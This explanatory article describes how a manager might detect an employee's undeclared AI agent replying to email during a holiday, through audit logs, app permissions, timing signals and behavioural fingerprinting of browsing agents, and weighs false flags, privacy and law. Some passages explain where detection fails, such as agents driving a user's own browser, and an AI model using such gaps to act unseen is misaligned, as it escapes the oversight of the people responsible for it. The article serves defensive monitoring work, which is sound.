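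## How managers can detect an agent acting for someone absent

Maya told her colleagues about her agent before she left. Suppose that Daniel, who handles customer complaints at the same company, goes on holiday for a week without telling anyone that he has left an agent answering his email. This is an undeclared agent, which acts through his account without his colleagues or employer knowing about it. On Wednesday a customer gets a detailed reply from Daniel's address 20 seconds after writing to him, and forwards it to Daniel's manager with a compliment.

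The manager wants to know whether software sent the reply and whether Daniel was supervising it. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Daniel might have an agent that drafts replies and waits for him to approve each one on his phone while he is on holiday, in which case a person has seen the message. Or the agent might be writing to customers unsupervised.

A manager can't tell from a reply's style whether an agent sent it or who, if anyone, read it first. Plenty of people paste chatbot text into emails they send themselves, and an agent's "Thanks, we'll look into it" reads just like a person's. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show the manager only whether AI wrote the words.

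### Hidden AI use and hidden agents

Many employees use AI without telling their employer. Ivanti, which sells software for managing and securing office computers, surveyed more than 6,000 office workers and 1,200 IT and security staff, according to Security Magazine's *32% of Employees Using AI Hide It From Their Employer* (2025). The survey found that 42% of office workers used AI at work. Ivanti's *Nearly a Third of Employees are Keeping Their AI-Driven Productivity a Secret* shows that the 32% is a share of those users, which implies that about 13% of office workers were hiding their AI use. Their reasons included liking the "secret advantage" (36%), worrying about losing their job (30%), and not wanting people to question their ability (27%).

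*Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work* (Shibu, 2025) reports a much higher figure from a survey by the consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 57% of more than 30,000 workers said they had used AI at work without disclosing it. The wording may explain much of the gap, since someone who once failed to mention using a chatbot fits KPMG's description but may not consider it a secret. Ivanti and KPMG also both sell help with the problem their surveys describe.

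Neither survey measured how many employees leave an agent working in their absence. Someone who has a chatbot polish a report without telling anyone is still at work and can read the result before anyone else.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an employee who secretly left an agent to deal with colleagues or customers during an absence. The nearest may be Noah Olson, a software engineer at a small roofing company in Ohio, who told Business Insider that he pasted his tasks into coding agents, cutting his working week from about 40 hours to 20. His employer didn't know, but Olson was at work, browsing Reddit and YouTube, and he started each task himself. CBS News describes holiday agents, but companies set those up.

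The lack of reported cases may mean that employees rarely use undeclared agents to cover their absence, or that those who aren't caught don't discuss it publicly. Either way, a manager who sees something odd has almost no evidence about how common undeclared agents are.

### Signals, from strongest to weakest

| Signal | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The audit log shows that an unfamiliar application sent the message | Software other than Daniel's usual mail program sent it | The company authorised the application, such as a customer database that sends replies |
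| An AI app has permission to use his account | Software could have acted for him | He tried the app once in March and forgot about it |
| His account sends messages while his laptop is off | The messages did not come from that laptop | He scheduled them before he left, or wrote them on his phone |
| His account is active during recorded leave | Someone or something is using it | He is checking his mail on holiday, or an authorised assistant is answering it |
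| Replies go out very fast or at odd hours | Nobody typed them from scratch at that moment | He is in another time zone, uses saved texts, or his phone sent a batch of drafts when it reconnected |

The audit log is the best evidence because the mail system writes it as the action happens and Daniel can't edit it. Microsoft offers a log of every request that apps make through Microsoft Graph. Each entry can include the application, the user, the device, the network address and the time. Practical 365's *What is the Microsoft Graph Activity Log?* explains that when an app sends email under delegated access, the log records both the app's ID and the user's. An administrator could use this to find that something other than Outlook had sent the reply in Daniel's name. The listed fields don't include the text of the email, so nobody has to read his correspondence. The company has to switch the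 log on beforehand and pay for a suitable licence and storage.

Microsoft's newer audit records also have a field for the type of agent, but Microsoft sets it to "notAgentic" for every standard user and application. If Daniel connected his agent as an ordinary app, an administrator who took that value literally would conclude that no agent was involved.

Google's workplace software lets administrators distinguish between an app's permission and its activity. Google's *OAuth log events* describes a "Grant" event, which means that Daniel authorised an app, and an "API call" event, which means that the app then did something. Google records API calls only in certain editions, such as Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, so a company with a cheaper edition may see that Daniel authorised an agent in March but not what it did in August. Google's *Access Evaluation log events* describes a separate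 log that shows when apps obtain access but records identical events only once in 24 hours, so an app that asked for access 50 times in a day could leave a single entry.

Checking which apps have permission to act for an employee is quicker than searching the logs. In Microsoft's admin centre, an administrator can open an application and see which permissions individual users have granted it. These permissions can point to an app or rule it out. For example, an app that can only read the absent employee's calendar did not send their email.

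Some companies may want an automatic alert. *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client* (2023), a detection rule from the security company Elastic, last updated in September 2026, raises one when an app that has not appeared in the previous 14 days opens someone's mail. Elastic wrote the rule to catch intruders and rates its noise as medium. The innocent explanations it lists include a new phone app, a customer database that the company has approved, and a Microsoft program that the person seldom uses.

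The rule would probably miss Daniel's agent if he had used it every day for a month before his holiday, because the app would no longer be new. Elastic's description refers to apps unusual for that user, but the published code appears to compare only the app's ID, so Daniel's agent might not raise an alert either if a colleague had used the same one the week before.

Signals based on timing are weaker because many ordinary habits produce them. NewCore's researchers could interpret requests that arrived while an employee's laptop was asleep because their gateway had already identified Grok Bot as the source. Without that identification, a manager knows only that the messages came from somewhere other than the laptop. Location is no more reliable. Google warns that the logged network address may belong to a VPN, a service that routes a person's traffic through another computer.

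None of these signals shows whether Daniel was supervising. The mail system receives the same request to send whether or not he first tapped "approve" in the agent's app. If evidence of supervision exists, the agent's maker probably has it. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a trial service that gives organisations transcripts of sessions with its office and coding agents, including the user's prompts, the tool calls and the times. If the transcripts showed a week of sent emails and no messages from Daniel to the agent, that would suggest he had left it unsupervised. But someone who hides an agent from their employer is unlikely to run it on the employer's account.

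### When the agent uses the employee's own browser

An agent that operates Daniel's own browser doesn't leave the best evidence. It opens his webmail, where he is already signed in, and clicks "Send". The mail system then records his account, his usual browser and perhaps his usual laptop. The log shows no separate application, and the list of apps shows no new permission. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* warns that such actions "look normal" to a company's systems.

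Small differences in typing and mouse movement may still reveal the agent. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded its visitors' behavior. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, with 1,000 runs for each agent. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

The agents' behaviour was much more distinctive than the technical details of their browsers, which were of limited use, especially when several agents shared the same browser. Some agents pasted text in one go, jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the screen, or repeatedly deleted and retyped text. A classifier trained on the data detected all seven agents, while a commercial bot-detection service from Cloudflare detected one.

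Daniel's manager can't easily copy this method. The researchers controlled the website, but the company doesn't control the code of Gmail or Outlook, so it would need software on Daniel's laptop to record his keystrokes and mouse movements. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people. People paste text too, and those who use dictation or other assistive software may work in ways that resemble an agent, so a test based on typing could wrongly flag disabled employees more often than others.

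An agent in the laptop's own browser needs the laptop to be on. If Daniel's laptop stays awake at his home all week while he is abroad, that is a clue that an agent is acting for him, though he may have forgotten to switch it off.

### How often a flag would be wrong

Suppose a company of 1,000 people combines several signals into one test, and 50 employees have an undeclared agent active. The test detects 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. These numbers are invented because nobody has published real ones.

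| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared agent active | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No undeclared agent | About 48 | About 902 | 950 |
| Total | About 88 | About 912 | 1,000 |

Although the test makes few mistakes about any one person, more than half of the people it flags have no undeclared agent, because it checks 950 employees without one and only 50 with one. If just ten employees had an undeclared agent, the test would find eight of them and wrongly flag about 50 others, so only about one flag in seven would be right.

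Frequent testing makes false flags more likely. If the company ran the test every week and the test's errors were random, an employee without an agent would have about an even chance of being falsely flagged at least once within three months.

A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 32 of the 40 true alarms and only two or three of the false ones. But the signals often share an innocent cause. An authorised assistant who covers Daniel's mailbox could account for an unfamiliar app, messages sent while his laptop is off and activity during his leave. A manager who counted these as three independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

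The company could improve accuracy more by keeping a register of declared agents, approved apps and assistants with access to another person's mail. If half of the false alarms came from arrangements that the company had approved and then forgotten, checking the register first would remove about 24 of them, leaving 64 alarms, of which 40 would be true.

With numbers like these, a flag gives a manager reason to ask Daniel about it, but not enough evidence to accuse him. Even a correct flag shows only that an agent was active, and Daniel may have approved every message it sent.

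### The dispute over monitoring

People who favour monitoring point first to the company's duties to others. Customers send Daniel their addresses, account details and sometimes medical problems, and his agent may pass all of this to a supplier the company has never checked. David Shepherd, an Ivanti executive, writes that 46% of office workers say their employer didn't provide some or all of the AI tools they use. Without monitoring, the company can't tell customers where their data went. The company may also have to pay any refund the agent promises.

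Opponents reply that monitoring treats everyone as a suspect to find a few people, and that the records it creates are themselves a danger. Meta's recent experience supports the second objection.

In April 2026, Meta began collecting keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and screen content from its US employees' work laptops to train AI agents to use software as people do. It promised that the data would "not be used for any other purpose", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition that opposed the programme and warned of possible breaches. Meta then let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

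According to an internal security notice in June, data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone inside Meta. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes documents that list "private conversations" and performance data among the contents. One employee said the data included personal tax and medical records (Quartz, 2026). A Meta spokesperson said the company had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. But its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the tracking programme had fallen short of the standards set in its own privacy review.

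An employee's complaint led Meta to pause the programme. The company rated the exposure Sev 2, one level less serious than the forum post incident. The programme was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

Meta's programme is weak evidence against monitoring in general, because a log of which app sent an email reveals far less than a screen recording. It is much better evidence against monitoring that could detect an agent in Daniel's browser, which would require much the same data as Meta's programme. A company that collected keystrokes from 1,000 people to find a handful of hidden agents would probably create a bigger risk than the one it removed. A company can instead accept missing some of these agents and rely on the logs it already keeps for security.

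Trust also affects how many agents stay hidden. Shepherd argues against simply banning unapproved tools, even though his company would presumably benefit from selling controls. He says a ban tends to make people more secretive, and he wants employees to be able to ask whether a tool is safe without fear of the reaction. Ivanti's survey gives this some support, since fear of losing a job was one of the main reasons for secrecy. If Daniel could declare his agent in five minutes and expect a calm answer, he would have less reason to hide it.

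### What the law requires of an employer

Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom limits how employers can monitor staff. Employers need a legal basis, must normally tell employees what they collect and why, and may collect only what the purpose requires. They also can't freely reuse data for an incompatible purpose, so a company that keeps access logs to catch intruders should say in advance if it also intends to look for undeclared agents. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, asks employers to choose the least intrusive method that works and to assess the risks before starting any monitoring likely to threaten workers' rights.

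In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of its monitoring.

A detection system may count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it evaluates staff. A model that scores every employee's activity for signs of an agent could well be covered, but a fixed rule that compares app IDs probably doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

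American employers generally have more freedom to monitor their own systems, although some states require notice. New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email or internet use. The rules may tighten: *Meta hits pause on AI-powered employee tracking after internal data leak* (Stephens, 2026) reports that US lawmakers were pushing for new limits in June. A company with staff in several places should have a lawyer check the current law in each.

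### What Daniel's manager should do

The manager should first ask an administrator to check the register and the list of apps. The administrator only needs to say whether any app had permission to send email from Daniel's account on Wednesday. The manager doesn't need to see Daniel's messages or a list of his other apps.

If an unexplained app turns up, the manager can first ask the colleague covering for Daniel, who may already know about it. If not, the manager could write to Daniel: "An app called X seems to have sent a customer a reply from your account on Wednesday. Do you recognise it?" This wording allows for Daniel being the victim, because an intruder with a stolen token can leave the same trace. If he doesn't recognise the app, the security team should treat it as a possible break-in.

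If Daniel recognises it, the manager can ask whether he sees the messages before they go out and whether the app records his approvals. He may not tell the truth, but the manager couldn't settle the matter from the mail system's logs either. If the only known message is correct and friendly, and the app has been switched off or has stopped sending, the conversation can wait until Daniel is back.

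While the manager waits for an answer, the administrator can withdraw the app's permission to send, leave Daniel's account working and turn on an out-of-office reply. If the agent works through his browser, there is no separate app to cut off, so the administrator has to end his sessions and prevent the laptop from signing in again. If the agent is already doing harm, such as promising refunds, the administrator restricts its access before anyone questions Daniel.

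An investigation needs a specific reason, such as an unapproved supplier holding a customer's data, or Daniel giving an explanation that doesn't match the log. It should cover the app and the dates in question, not his whole mailbox. Microsoft's session IDs link the actions that followed from a single sign-in, so investigators can trace what the app did across mail and other services without searching everything Daniel has done. They should look at times and recipients before they open any message. Daniel should hear the findings and reply before anyone decides on a punishment.

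A Dutch employer that quickly dismissed an employee lost in court. IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats*, which relies on a Bulgarian news site's account of the ruling, describes a recruitment consultant on sick leave in June 2025. Colleagues cleaning his work laptop found that he had asked ChatGPT how much severance pay to demand. The firm dismissed him ten days later on seven grounds, including doubts about his integrity.

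In May 2026 the court held that the firm had not substantiated all seven and that the dismissal could not stand. It called the consultant's conduct partly blameworthy but not serious enough for immediate dismissal, and awarded him about £6,500 before tax. He had used a chatbot, not an agent, so the case doesn't settle what would happen to Daniel. The court also noted that there was no evidence the firm had ever prohibited personal use of its laptops. Daniel's company would be in a similar position if it had no rule about agents. One sentence in the staff handbook would be enough to require anyone who lets software send messages from a work account to register the software and name the person who will supervise it.
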